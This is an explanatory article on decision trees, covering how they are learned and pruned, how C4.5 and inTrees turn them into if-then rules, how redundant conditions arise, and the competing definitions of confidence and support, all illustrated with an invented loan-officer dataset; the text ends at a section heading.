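# Rules Extracted from Decision Trees: Confidence, Support and Their Limits as Explanations of Behaviour

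## How a decision tree is learned from classified data

A decision tree is a model that classifies things by applying a short series of tests. Since the 1960s, statisticians and computer scientists have written programs that build such trees from examples whose classes are already recorded. Much of the trees' appeal is that anyone can follow the tests from the top to an end point and write the path as an if-then rule, such as "if the applicant has debts and a low income, then refuse". Such a rule usually comes with its confidence, which is how often the conclusion holds when the conditions do, and its support, which is how much of the data the rule accounts for.

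People use these rules to explain decisions as well as to predict them. A tree fitted to a loan officer's past decisions seems to describe how the officer decides, and a tree fitted to a neural network's outputs seems to describe how the network produces them. How far we can trust these descriptions depends partly on how the learning program builds the tree.

### Cases, features and labels

A decision tree is learned from a table in which each row is a case, one recorded decision or event. Most columns hold features, which are properties of the case such as an applicant's income, and one column holds the label, the class that the case received. The program looks for a tree that leads from the features to the label, both for the cases in the table and for cases outside it. Quinlan (1986) points out in *Induction of Decision Trees* that no tree can separate two cases that have identical features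 but different labels.

A label may record an outcome in the world (the borrower defaulted), a person's choice (the officer refused the loan) or the output of a trained model (the scoring program returned "high risk"). Quinlan's list of applications includes both outcomes and choices, since the classes in medical diagnosis could be disease states or possible therapies, which a doctor chooses. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) warn in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that a classifier trained on records of human decisions can take over the prejudices in them. They also describe how researchers train readable models to imitate a "black box", a model whose internal logic its users cannot inspect, by treating its answers as the correct labels.

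Tree learning works on counts of labels, so the arithmetic is the same whether the labels record defaults, refusals or model outputs. The user has to remember which of these the labels record.

In an invented example, one officer has decided 200 loan applications and refused 80. The record holds two features for each applicant: whether they have existing debts and whether their income is low.

| Applicant | Cases | Refused | Approved |
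|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, low income | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Debts, income not low | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| No debts, low income | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| No debts, income not low | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 120 |

The label here is the officer's choice, and the table has no column for whether the applicants would have repaid.

### Choosing the first test

The program begins with all 200 cases in one group at the root, the top of the tree. It tries every available test and keeps the one that splits the cases into groups with the least mixed labels. Two measures of this mixture, called impurity, are in common use.

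The Gini impurity of a group is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. It equals the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. With two classes, it ranges from 0, when every case has the same label, to 0.5, when the classes are equally common. Entropy is minus the sum of p × log₂ p over the classes, where p is the share of each class. It ranges from 0 to 1 bit for two classes, and Quinlan interprets it as the expected information needed to state the class of a case from the group.

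At the root, the shares are 0.4 refused and 0.6 approved, so the Gini impurity is 1 − 0.16 − 0.36 = 0.480. A split on debts gives one group of 90 applicants with debts, of whom the officer refused 61 (impurity 0.437), and another of 110 without debts, of whom he refused 19 (0.286). The program weights each group's impurity by its size, so the average is (90 × 0.437 + 110 × 0.286) / 200 = 0.354. A split on income instead gives 80 applicants with 54 refusals (0.439) and 120 with 26 refusals (0.339), for a weighted average of 0.379. The program splits on debts first because that split has the lower average impurity.

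| First test | Gini impurity | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Errors if each group gets its majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 0.971 | – | 80 |
| Debts | 0.354 | 0.773 | 0.198 | 48 |
| Income | 0.379 | 0.816 | 0.155 | 52 |

Information gain is the fall in entropy. Both measures rank the same attribute first here, but the margin is small enough that income could come first in a somewhat different sample of applications.

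If the record held income as a sum of money, the program would also have to find the cut-off. *Decision Trees*, the user guide for the tree learner in the popular Python library scikit-learn, describes the usual procedure, which is to sort the distinct values, take the midpoint between each neighbouring pair as a candidate cut-off, and score every candidate in the way just shown.

Information gain has a known bias towards features with many values. Suppose the table also recorded the application number. A split with one branch per number would put each application in its own group, so every group would be pure and the gain would be the full 0.971 bits, although the number is useless for classifying the next applicant. Quinlan reports that a research group working on a medical problem found that its program chose the patient's age, in nine ranges, over features that specialists judged more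 relevant. His later program, C4.5, divides the gain by the entropy of the group sizes. For the application number, that entropy is log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits, and the ratio is 0.127. For debts, the entropy is 0.993 bits and the ratio is 0.199, so debts again scores higher. Restricting the program to two-way splits also helps, but only partly, because a feature with more distinct values still offers more thresholds and so more chances of a good score by luck.

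### Splitting again

The program repeats the procedure inside each group. Among the 90 applicants with debts, a split on income lowers the Gini impurity from 0.437 to 0.313. The split produces a group of 50, of whom the officer refused 45, and a group of 40, of whom he approved 24.

Among the 110 applicants without debts, the same split lowers the impurity only from 0.286 to 0.274. The officer approved 21 of the 30 applicants with a low income and 70 of the 80 others, so "approve" is the majority on both sides. The split therefore changes no predictions, and the tree is wrong about 19 of the 110 with or without it. Gini impurity still falls because the class shares differ between the two sides, while the error count changes only if a split changes the majority class on one side.

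Leaving that last split out gives the following tree.

```
Debts?
  yes -> Low income?
           yes -> refuse    (45 of 50)
           no  -> approve   (24 of 40)
  no  -> approve            (91 of 110)
```

A leaf is an end point of the tree with its predicted class, and a path is the sequence of tests from the top to a leaf. This tree has three leaves, so it has three paths, and a reader can turn each path into a rule. The tree misclassifies 5 + 16 + 19 = 40 of the 200 cases, or 20%.

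Two of the leaves are far from pure. Quinlan considered labelling a mixed leaf with either the class share, as a probability, or the more common class. He expected the majority class to produce fewer errors, and found that it did. Current software keeps both the class share and the majority class. Under the majority label, the prediction in the middle leaf is "approve" for all 40 applicants, although the officer refused 16 of them.

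The search is greedy, meaning that at each point the program takes the test that looks best at that moment and never revises the choice. This makes it fast, but it can miss a pair of tests that work only in combination. Suppose an officer refused every applicant who had either debts or a low income but not both, and approved everyone else, with 50 applicants in each of the four combinations of debt and income. Either test alone leaves both sides half refused and half approved, so neither lowers the impurity. Together they would classify every case correctly, but a greedy program that requires some improvement before it splits would stop at the root.

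### Stopping and pruning

Without a stopping rule, the program would keep splitting until every leaf was pure or no features remained. With many features, this produces leaves of one or two cases each and a tree that fits chance patterns in its data, which is called overfitting. Even a feature with random values almost always shows some gain, because the class shares on the two sides of a split are rarely exactly equal.

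One remedy is to stop splitting early, typically by setting a maximum depth, a minimum number of cases in a leaf, or a minimum fall in impurity. scikit-learn's documentation recommends starting with a depth of three and a leaf size of five. Quinlan tried a minimum gain but was not satisfied, because a threshold high enough to exclude irrelevant features also excluded relevant ones. He had more success with a chi-square test, which compares the counts in each group with those expected if the feature had no bearing on the label. Among the 110 applicants without debts, about 5 of the 30 with low incomes would be expected to be refused, and 9 were. The statistic is 4.7, below the 6.6 needed at the 99% level he suggests, so this group is not split. For the 90 applicants with debts it is 25.4, so that group is split, which produces the three-leaf tree. At the more usual 95% level the threshold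 is 3.8, so both groups would be split and the tree would have four leaves.

The other remedy is to let the tree grow too large and then cut it back, which is called pruning. It has an advantage in cases like that of the officer with the odd combination rule, because a program that keeps growing past a useless first split can still reach the useful second one. The standard version scores each tree T as

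R(T) + α × (number of leaves),

where R(T) is the share of cases the tree gets wrong and α is a penalty on each leaf. The program looks for the branch whose removal costs the least accuracy per leaf saved, removes it, and repeats. In the loan example the split of the no-debts group saves no errors, so any α above zero removes it. The income split among applicants with debts saves 8 errors in 200 and survives until α passes 0.04. The debts split saves a further 32 and goes only when α passes 0.16, which leaves a single leaf reading "approve". The value of α is thus a choice about how much detail the rules should carry.

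Software packages define R(T) differently. scikit-learn uses the total impurity of the leaves instead of the error rate. The extra split in the no-debts group lowers this total from 0.298 to 0.292, so pruning keeps the four-leaf tree until α passes about 0.007. Such a tree may have two neighbouring leaves that predict the same class, in which case the test between them does not change the decision.

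Choosing α or judging how good a tree is requires held-out data, which are cases that were not used to build the tree. The 40 errors above were made on the same applications used to build the tree, and the error rate on new applications could well be higher. Quinlan trained trees on a random 20% of 715 distinct chess positions, 65% of which belonged to one class, and tested them on the rest. The trees classified more than 84% of the held-out positions correctly, compared with about 65% for always guessing the larger class. In a simpler task with 1,987 cases, the figure was 98%.

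With few cases, holding back a large part for testing leaves little data for growing the tree, so programs usually use cross-validation instead. The program divides the cases into, say, ten parts, grows a tree on nine, counts its errors on the tenth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part once. It then picks the α with the lowest average error and prunes the tree grown on all the data with that α.

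### Origins

Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, traces the method to 1963, when Morgan and Sonquist published Automatic Interaction Detection (AID), a program that predicted numerical quantities by repeatedly splitting the data. Messenger and Mandell extended it to predict classes in 1972. Statisticians were slow to take an interest, and some were critical. Einhorn showed by simulation in 1972 that AID could overfit severely. *Classification and Regression Trees* (CART), by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone, revived the subject in 1984. CART kept AID's greedy search but replaced its stopping rules with pruning and cross-validation.

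Decision tree learning also developed separately within artificial intelligence. In 1966 Hunt, Marin and Stone described the Concept Learning System, which looked several tests ahead before choosing one and could need a lot of computation. Quinlan developed ID3 from it after Donald Michie set him the task of deciding, from board features alone, whether a certain kind of chess endgame was lost within a fixed number of moves. ID3 chose tests by information gain instead of looking ahead. Quinlan's best-known paper, from 1986, cites a 1979 description of ID3, although some accounts date the algorithm to 1986. C4.5 followed in 1993, with thresholds for numerical features, the gain ratio, and a procedure for converting the finished tree into a set of rules. It prunes by a heuristic formula instead of cross-validation, and Loh notes that its trees are often substantially larger than those of other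 methods.

### Software and exact search in 2025 and 2026

Most trees grown today still come from these designs. scikit-learn implements an optimised version of CART, but it accepts only numerical features, so users must first recode a feature such as occupation as numbers. In R, a programming language for statistics, the common choice is rpart, which its developers describe in Therneau and Atkinson (2019), *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*. According to the course text *Trees in R*, it is called rpart because a company had trademarked "CART" and another package had already taken the name "tree". Ridgeway (2025), *Classification and regression trees*, teaches the routine that CART introduced in 1984, using rpart to grow the tree and ten-fold cross-validation to choose its size. The WEKA suite implements C4.5 under the name J48, and C4.5's successor, C5.0,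 is a proprietary product.

Exact search has become practical for small trees. An exact method finds the best tree of a given depth and proves that no better one exists. van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026), in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, define the best tree as the one with the lowest sum of errors plus a penalty for each test. Finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows. A greedy tree can in theory be larger than the best one by any factor, but the difference is more modest in practice. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite several studies in which exact search improved accuracy on new cases by a few percentage points.

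There are two main ways to find the best tree. One is to write the problem as equations or logical constraints and give it to a general-purpose solver. This is flexible, since the user can add further constraints, but van der Linden and colleagues say it typically handles only trees of depth up to three and fewer than a thousand cases. The other way is to use a search designed around the structure of trees. Once the program has chosen a test, the best subtree on one side does not depend on the best subtree on the other, so it can solve the two separately and store the results for reuse. It can also discard any partial tree that could not beat the best complete tree found so far, however it was completed. Such programs include DL8.5 and GOSDT (both 2020), MurTree (2022), ConTree (2025) and CODT (2026).

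Depth still limits exact search for an optimal tree. When van der Linden and colleagues compared 18 search strategies with a limit of 15 minutes per run, CODT and ConTree solved the smallest dataset at depth three in milliseconds, but at larger depths every strategy ran out of time on almost every dataset. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, point out that interrupting this kind of program typically leaves an incomplete or lopsided tree, which may be worse than a greedy one. Some newer methods therefore aim to have a good tree available at any moment. SPLIT, from 2025, instead searches exactly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves.

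Vidal and Ferry note that large collections of trees, such as random forests, are still more accurate than a single tree on complex prediction tasks, and that building the collection from optimal trees does not reliably improve it. The main reason to use a single tree is that a person can read it.

For the loan table, the greedy tree happens to make as few errors as any tree can. No tree can separate applicants who share both features, so every tree must make at least 5 + 16 + 9 + 10 = 40 errors, and the greedy tree, which has three leaves, makes exactly 40. A tree that tests income first, and then debts among applicants with low incomes, also has three leaves and makes 40 errors.

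## Turning a tree into if-then rules

To turn a tree into rules, a program follows each path from the top to a leaf, joins the tests along the way with "and", and takes the leaf's class as the conclusion. The loan tree gives three rules.

| Rule | Applicants who meet the conditions | Conclusion holds for | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| If debts and low income, then refuse | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| If debts and income not low, then approve | 40 | 24 | 60% |
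| If no debts, then approve | 110 | 91 | 83% |

Every applicant meets the conditions of exactly one rule. An applicant can take only one branch at each test, and any two paths split at some test, so no applicant can match two rules. Each test has a branch for every answer, so every applicant matches at least one. The main exception is an applicant with a missing value. C4.5 sends that applicant down every branch of the test that needs the value, and weights each branch in proportion to the number of training cases that took it.

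Because these rules never overlap, their order does not matter, and a reader can understand each one on its own. They are often longer than necessary, so people usually shorten them. A rule with fewer conditions covers more cases, and the shortened rules may overlap or leave gaps.

### Overlaps, gaps and order

Suppose someone shortens the loan rules to "if low income, then refuse" and "if no debts, then approve". The 30 applicants with a low income and no debts now meet both rules, which give opposite decisions. The 40 applicants with debts and an income that is not low meet neither. The user needs a way to choose between conflicting rules, as well as a default rule that gives a class to any case no other rule covers.

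One solution is a rule list, also known as a decision list. The program goes through the rules in a fixed order and applies the first one whose conditions the case meets, with the default rule at the end. The rules in a rule set have no order, so if several apply and disagree, the program might follow the one with the highest confidence or combine their predictions by voting.

The order of the rules can change the predictions. With the approval rule first and "approve" as the default, the short list makes the same predictions as the tree, including the same 40 errors. With the refusal rule first, the list refuses the 30 applicants who have a low income and no debts. The officer approved 21 of them, so the errors rise to 52.

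The order also affects how we should read each rule. When the approval rule comes first, "if low income, then refuse" applies only to applicants with debts, and it is right for 45 of 50. Outside the list, the same rule covers all 80 applicants with low incomes and is right for only 54. The list leaves the condition "has debts" unstated, and a rule further down a long list can have many unstated conditions. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) similarly argues that predictions from the last rules in a list are especially hard to explain.

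### How C4.5 shortens and selects rules

In *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1987) proposed using the training cases twice, first to generalise each rule and then to refine the whole collection. He reported that the final rules were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases. C4.5 contains a later version of the method, often called C4.5rules. Frank and Witten describe it as a five-stage process in *Generating Accurate Rule Sets Without Global Optimization*.

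The program first writes one rule for each path through an unpruned tree. If the loan tree also splits the no-debts group, it has four leaves and gives four rules.

In the second stage, the program shortens each rule separately by dropping conditions one at a time, as long as this does not raise the rule's estimated error. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It is higher than the error rate in the training data, by a wider margin when the rule covers few cases. The four loan rules change as follows.

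| Rule from the full tree | Errors | Shortened rule | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts and low income: refuse | 5 of 50 | unchanged | 5 of 50 |
| Debts and income not low: approve | 16 of 40 | Income not low: approve | 26 of 120 |
| No debts and low income: approve | 9 of 30 | No debts: approve | 19 of 110 |
| No debts and income not low: approve | 10 of 80 | unchanged | 10 of 80 |

In the third stage, C4.5 selects a subset of the rules for each class. Following the minimum description length principle, it chooses the subset that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its exceptions. The last approval rule in the table covers only applicants whom the other two approval rules already cover. It adds length without correcting any errors, so C4.5 leaves it out.

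The fourth stage orders the classes so that when rules for different classes conflict, the earlier class is used. C4.5 starts with the class whose rules cover the fewest cases from other classes. Here that is "refuse", with 5 such cases against 35 for "approve". The program then chooses a default class, normally the most common one among the training cases that no rule covers. The loan rules cover everyone, so it uses the most common class overall, "approve".

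In the last stage, the program deletes whole rules as long as this lowers the number of errors on the training data. No deletion brings the loan rules below 40 errors, so all three stay. Yet the default makes both approval rules unnecessary, since "if debts and low income, then refuse; otherwise approve" gives the same predictions. This shortest version puts 150 applicants into one group, so it no longer shows that the officer approved some kinds of applicant in that group far more often than others.

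Shortening rules helps most when a tree repeats the same tests in different branches. Suppose an officer refuses anyone with debts and a low income, and also anyone with a new job and no guarantor. A tree that tests debts first needs the job and guarantor tests in two places, once for applicants without debts and once for applicants with debts whose income is not low. The resulting paths have three and four conditions, but both shorten to "if new job and no guarantor, then refuse". Researchers call this repetition the replicated subtree problem.

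Frank and Witten point out two drawbacks of the procedure. A rule can only combine tests from one path of the original tree, and the running time on noisy data can grow with the cube of the number of cases. Their own program, PART, grows part of a pruned tree, keeps the leaf that covers the most cases as a rule, removes those cases and starts again with the rest, which produces a rule list without the procedure's later stages. On 34 datasets, PART was significantly more accurate than C4.5 on nine and significantly less accurate on six. Frank and Witten consider this very weak evidence that PART is better.

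They also warn that a program can shorten a rule too early. In their invented example, a rule with one condition is wrong for 5 of the 35 held-out cases it covers. The empty rule, which assigns the same class to every case, is wrong for 14 of 110. Because the empty rule has a lower error rate, the program drops the condition and never finds the small group that belongs to the other class. The shorter rule looks better only because it covers many easy cases. Similarly, when C4.5 drops "debts" from the second loan rule, the error rate falls from 40% to 22% because the rule now also covers 80 applicants without debts, most of whom the officer approved.

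### Rules from many trees

A random forest may contain hundreds of trees, each with its own rules, so the combined set is large and many of its rules overlap. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) presents a method and an R package for reducing such a set to a readable one.

The inTrees program first extracts the rules from every tree in a forest. Each tree learns from only part of the data, so the class at a leaf may be unreliable. The program can keep just a rule's conditions and choose the most common class among all training cases that meet them. It then measures the share of cases each rule covers, the rule's error rate and its number of conditions.

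To shorten a rule, inTrees tests each condition in turn and removes it if leaving it out raises the error by less than a set fraction of its current value, such as 5%. In Deng's example, a rule with three conditions has an error of 10%. Leaving out the third condition would double the error, so inTrees keeps it. Leaving out the second raises the error only to 10.4%, so inTrees removes it. Leaving out the first would then raise the error to 30%, so inTrees keeps that one too. Deng does not try to find the best order for testing the conditions.

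Many of the remaining rules will be near copies of each other. inTrees therefore builds a new table with one column per rule, recording whether each case meets that rule's conditions. It then searches for a small set of columns that together predict the class, with a penalty for long rules.

The program can also arrange the rules in a list. It repeatedly picks the rule with the lowest error on the remaining cases, then removes the cases it covers. It breaks ties by higher coverage, then by fewer conditions. From the three rules of the loan tree, it would first pick the refusal rule, with an error of 10%, and then "if no debts, then approve", with an error of 17%. For the last 40 applicants, the remaining rule and a plain default of "approve" have the same error and coverage, so the program picks the default, which has fewer conditions. The list summarises the forest but may give different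 predictions for some cases.

### Redundant conditions

C4.5 and inTrees drop conditions on statistical grounds, which can change the predictions. A condition on a path is redundant, and can be dropped without changing any predictions, if the tree predicts the same class for every case that meets the other conditions.

In the second loan rule, "if debts and income not low, then approve", the debts condition is redundant because the tree approves everyone whose income is not low, with or without debts. The condition appears only because the program tested debts first. The rule reads as if debts counted in favour of approval, although the officer approved only 29 of the 90 applicants with debts, compared with 91 of the 110 without.

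The same thing happens in a well-known tree for sorting heart attack patients by risk, from the 1984 CART book. One path gives the rule "if minimum systolic blood pressure is above 91, age is above 62.5 and sinus tachycardia is present, then high risk". The tree also puts every patient with a pressure of 91 or below in the high-risk class, so the rule's blood pressure condition is redundant. A reader who sees only this rule could easily conclude that higher blood pressure adds to the danger, although the warning sign in this tree is low pressure.

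Removing a redundant condition does not change the tree's predictions, but it changes the rule's confidence. With the "debts" condition, the loan rule holds for 24 of 40 applicants (60%); without it, for 94 of 120 (78%). Both figures are correct, but the second describes a larger group, two thirds of whom have no debts. If an applicant with debts asks why the tree approved her, "because your income is not low" is a complete answer. Adding that the officer approves 78% of people like her would be misleading, because he approved 60% of the applicants who had debts and an income that was not low.

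A feature that is redundant in a rule can still be related to the outcome. Among applicants whose income is not low, the officer approved 60% of those with debts and 88% of those without. The chi-square statistic for this difference is 11.9, well above the 6.6 needed at the 99% level. "Debts" is redundant in the rule only because both approval rates are above one half, so approval is the majority class with or without debts.

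Conversely, a condition can change the tree's decision without being statistically significant. Suppose the tree split the 40 applicants who have debts and an income that is not low according to the day of the decision, and the officer had refused 9 of 16 on Mondays and 7 of 24 on other days. The tree would refuse on Mondays and approve otherwise, so "Monday" would not be redundant. But the chi-square statistic is only 2.9, below even the 3.8 needed at the 95% level, so the difference could easily be chance.

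*Relevance-Aware Rule* (2026) builds a method around this distinction. It attributes irrelevant conditions to the way trees grow, since each leaf inherits every test above it, whether or not the test still matters there. A purely logical check tests only whether the predicted class stays the same when a condition is removed. The paper's method also keeps conditions that affect the rule's reliability, and removes a condition only when both the tree's structure and the data show it to be unnecessary.

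### How much longer a path can be than its explanation

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give the logical idea an exact form. Take a path that leads to class c, and let Sᵢ be the values that the path allows for feature i. A set Z of features from the path is sufficient if, for every possible case x,

(xᵢ is in Sᵢ for every i in Z) → the tree assigns class c to x.

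A path explanation is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. This is an abductive path explanation; a contrastive one identifies what would have to change for the prediction to change. A path is redundant if it tests any feature that is not in its explanation. The second loan rule's path is redundant because it tests debts and income, while its only path explanation is income.

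One path can have several explanations, so a feature that is redundant for one may be necessary in another. In one tree, Izza and colleagues found a path of ten tests with 39 different explanations. The definition also covers every combination of values, including those that never occur in practice, although one version of their method lets the user exclude impossible combinations.

A path can provably be longer than its explanation by any factor. Suppose an officer refuses anyone who shows at least one of m warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, its presence leads to a refusal and its absence leaves the same problem with one sign fewer, so the tree has to test the signs one after another. Its longest path to a refusal has m conditions, with the first m − 1 signs absent and the last present. But the last sign is enough for a refusal by itself, so the explanation has only one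 condition.

With ten signs, nine of the ten conditions on that path are redundant, and each of the nine makes the absence of something bad look like a reason for the refusal. Testing the signs in a different order or looking for a smaller tree does not help, because the argument applies to every tree that classifies all cases correctly.

The loan tree is the smallest instance of this proof. It approves anyone who has no debts or whose income is not low. Whichever condition the tree tests first is redundant in one of the approval rules. If it tests income first, for example, "low income" is redundant in the rule "if low income and no debts, then approve". Izza and colleagues show more generally that a tree can avoid redundant paths only if the classes can be described by rules that do not overlap and contain no unnecessary conditions. The two shortest approval rules, "no debts" and "income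 not low", overlap, so every tree that makes these predictions has some redundancy.

### Finding and removing redundant conditions

Redundant conditions are easy to remove. The program takes the features on a path one at a time, lets each have any value, and walks through the tree again, following every branch that the remaining conditions allow. It removes the feature from the rule unless it can reach a leaf with a different class.

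For the second loan rule, the program first tries removing the condition on debts while keeping "income not low". Either branch at the top of the tree is now possible, but both lead to "approve", so the rule doesn't need the debts condition. The program then tries removing the income condition as well. This allows the path through debts and low income, which ends in "refuse", so the rule must keep the income condition.

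Shortening the explanation for one path takes time that grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. The result cannot be shortened further, but another explanation of the same path may have fewer features. Finding the shortest explanation is NP-hard.

### How common redundancy is

Izza and colleagues tested two tree-learning programs on 67 public datasets. Interpretable AI (IAI) is a commercial tool designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) is an older program, which they ran with pruning. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees were redundant. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible combinations of feature values, respectively.

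Redundancy varies widely around these averages. IAI's tree for a dataset of car evaluations had 22 paths, of which 86% were redundant. Its tree for a lending dataset had 23 paths, of which 73% were redundant, and its tree for handwritten digits had 61 paths, none of them redundant. In the listed IAI results, on average 17% to 45% of the features in a redundant path were unnecessary, depending on the dataset. In trees of at most six levels, that usually means one or two conditions.

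Deeper trees had far more redundancy. In an ITI tree for thyroid data, the result of one path with 40 tests could be explained using only five or six features. Comparing tests with features somewhat exaggerates the redundancy, because ITI often tests the same feature several times on one path.

Exact search does not solve the problem. The table shows published trees from earlier studies, most of them built by programs that search for the best small tree. It also includes the greedy CART for comparison. The Monk datasets are artificial test problems, and COMPAS contains criminal records used to predict reoffending.

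| Dataset | Program | Paths | Redundant paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk 1 | BinOCT | 7 | 28% |
| Monk 1 | OSDT | 7 | 57% |
| Tic-tac-toe | BinOCT | 8 | 75% |
| Tic-tac-toe | OSDT | 8 | 75% |
| COMPAS | OSDT | 5 | 60% |
| Monk 2 | GOSDT | 9 | 55% |
| Monk 2 | CART | 16 | 62% |

The exact methods produce smaller trees, but even a small tree has to test one feature first, so every path includes that test. Izza and colleagues also examined 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every tree had at least one redundant path. In the heart attack tree from the CART book, two of the four paths were redundant.

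They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. The conclusion depends heavily on that definition. As *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* acknowledges, a redundant explanation is not incorrect, since the full path guarantees the prediction. Removing the redundancy from an IAI tree also took an average of only 0.06 seconds, while growing the tree took 70. The results are a good reason to check a rule for redundant conditions before interpreting each one, but a weaker reason to stop using trees.

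### Growing trees with shorter rules

Another approach is to grow a tree whose paths use few features. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, define the explanation size of a leaf as the number of different features tested on the way to it. They average this over the cases, so leaves with many cases count for more. In the loan tree, 90 applicants reach a leaf after tests on two features and 110 after a test on one, so the average is 1.45. The average is 1.40 for the equally accurate tree that tests income first.

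The SER-DT algorithm looks for tests that divide the remaining work fairly evenly. This work depends on how many pairs of cases with different classes are still together. Among these tests, the algorithm favours features already used on the path by multiplying their Gini score by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.97, a feature already on the path is chosen if its score is within about 3% of the best new one. If no test divides the work evenly enough, the algorithm uses two tests on one feature to split the cases into three groups.

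Souza and colleagues compared SER-DT with CART on 20 datasets, limiting the trees to a depth of six. Average accuracy was almost identical, at 82.3% for SER-DT and 82.2% for CART, but SER-DT's explanations used an average of 2.93 features, compared with 3.97 for CART's. On a dataset of credit card defaults, the average was 1.45 features for SER-DT and 4.29 for CART, with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy differed more on some other datasets. SER-DT was three percentage points less accurate than CART at recognising letters and seven points more accurate on a dataset of motor faults.

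Explanation size counts every feature on a path, whether or not the prediction depends on it, so a tree with short paths can still have redundant conditions. If we remove the redundant condition from either loan tree, 50 applicants need two features and 150 need one, and the average falls to 1.25. The two methods work well together because one shortens the paths and the other removes redundant conditions from them. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) takes an approach related to Souza's, limiting the number of steps in each decision without claiming that the resulting explanations are as short as possible.

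Other recent work simplifies the whole tree. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a 1950s method for simplifying logical expressions, to convert a tree into the shortest logical formula that gives the same predictions. Both loan trees produce the formula "debts and low income" for refusal and "no debts or income not low" for approval, because the trees differ only in the order of their tests, which the formulas leave out.

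A whole rule can also be redundant if other rules cover the same cases. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) notes that the order in which a program removes redundant rules can affect which ones remain. Suppose a rule set approves applicants with no debts, applicants whose income is not low, and applicants with debts whose income is not low. If the program starts by removing the third rule, it keeps the two shorter ones. If it starts by removing the second, it keeps "no debts" and "debts and income not low", the tree's original approval rules. Both sets approve the same 150 applicants, but only the second gives the impression that debts can help.

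## Confidence, coverage and support: definitions and sampling error

A rule sorts the cases by whether they meet its conditions and by whether they received the class in its conclusion. For the rule "if debts and low income, then refuse", this gives a table of four counts and their totals.

| | Refused | Approved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts and low income | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 35 | 115 | 150 |
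| All | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Let a be the number of cases that meet both the conditions and the conclusion (45), n the number that meet the conditions (50), and N the number in the whole table (200). The three measures are then

coverage = n/N = 50/200 = 25%

confidence = a/n = 45/50 = 90%

support = a/N = 45/200 = 22.5%

Coverage is the share of applicants to whom the rule applies, and confidence is the share of those applicants whom the officer refused. Support is coverage multiplied by confidence, so any two of the measures give the third.

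The rule captures the same 45 cases out of all 80 refusals, or 56%, a share that machine learning researchers call recall. A rule can have high confidence and still capture only a small part of its class. Here, the refusal rule does not explain the officer's other 35 refusals.

Each case matches exactly one of a tree's rules, so the rules' coverages add up to 100% and their supports add up to the tree's accuracy. For the loan tree, the supports of 22.5%, 12% and 45.5% add up to 80%, which matches the 40 errors in 200 cases.

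### Where the terms come from

The terms come from research on shopping baskets. In *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993) wanted to find every rule of the form "90% of the transactions that include bread and butter also include milk" in a retailer's sales records. They called the 90% the rule's confidence factor. They defined its support (a/N) as the fraction of all transactions that contain every product in the rule, including the one in the conclusion.

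This definition makes the search manageable because adding a product to a set can never increase the number of baskets that contain the whole set. Once a program finds that a set is too rare, it can ignore every larger set that includes it. The program finds the common sets first, then calculates each rule's confidence by dividing the support of the whole set by the support of the rule's conditions.

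A decision tree program does not search this way, and it predicts a fixed class column, whereas a shopping rule can have any product as its conclusion. Authors and software companies still adopted the two words, but they disagree about what "support" means.

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences*, give a/N as the typical definition of support. Their 2018 review of how cognitive biases may affect the interpretation of rule-based models allowed either a/N or the plain count a. In one of the review's examples, 100 films meet a rule's conditions and 80 of them fit its conclusion. The review gives the support as 100, which is n, although its own definitions would make it 80/N or 80.

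Oracle's database manual calculates support as n/N, the share of all records that satisfy a rule's conditions. Oracle's *Decision Tree* gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 customers satisfy the conditions, and 75 of those 100 are likely to spend more. It reports a confidence of 75% and a support of 10%. Under the 1993 definition, which counts only records that match both the conditions and the predicted outcome, the support would be 7.5%.

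Some programs let the user choose between the two fractions. In arules, an R package for association rules, the setting is called originalSupport. Hahsler and Gruen (2025), in *ASparameter-classes*, explain that the default is a/N and that the alternative, n/N, is also called coverage. The statistics program Genstat has a similar option, with the choices "All Items" and "Antecedents only" (VSNi, *Derive Association Rules Options*).

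Some descriptions of rules don't use the word "support". IBM's *Association Rules node* describes a rule as 84% reliable and applying to 17% of the data, or 173 records. Togaware's *Rules Using Rpart Plot* shows how an add-on to rpart prints each rule of a tree with its "cover", the percentage of the training data that ends up in the rule's leaf.

The "support" of the refusal rule could therefore be correctly given as 22.5%, 45, 25% or 50, depending on the definition. Definitions based on a and n give similar values when confidence is high, but very different ones for a rule that rarely holds. If 50 applicants met a rule's conditions and its conclusion held for none of them, a/N would be zero, although 50 cases are good evidence that the rule is wrong. This is one argument for n/N. The refusal rule's confidence of 90% likewise rests on all 50 applicants with debts and low incomes, including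 the five who were approved.

### Why confidence needs a base rate

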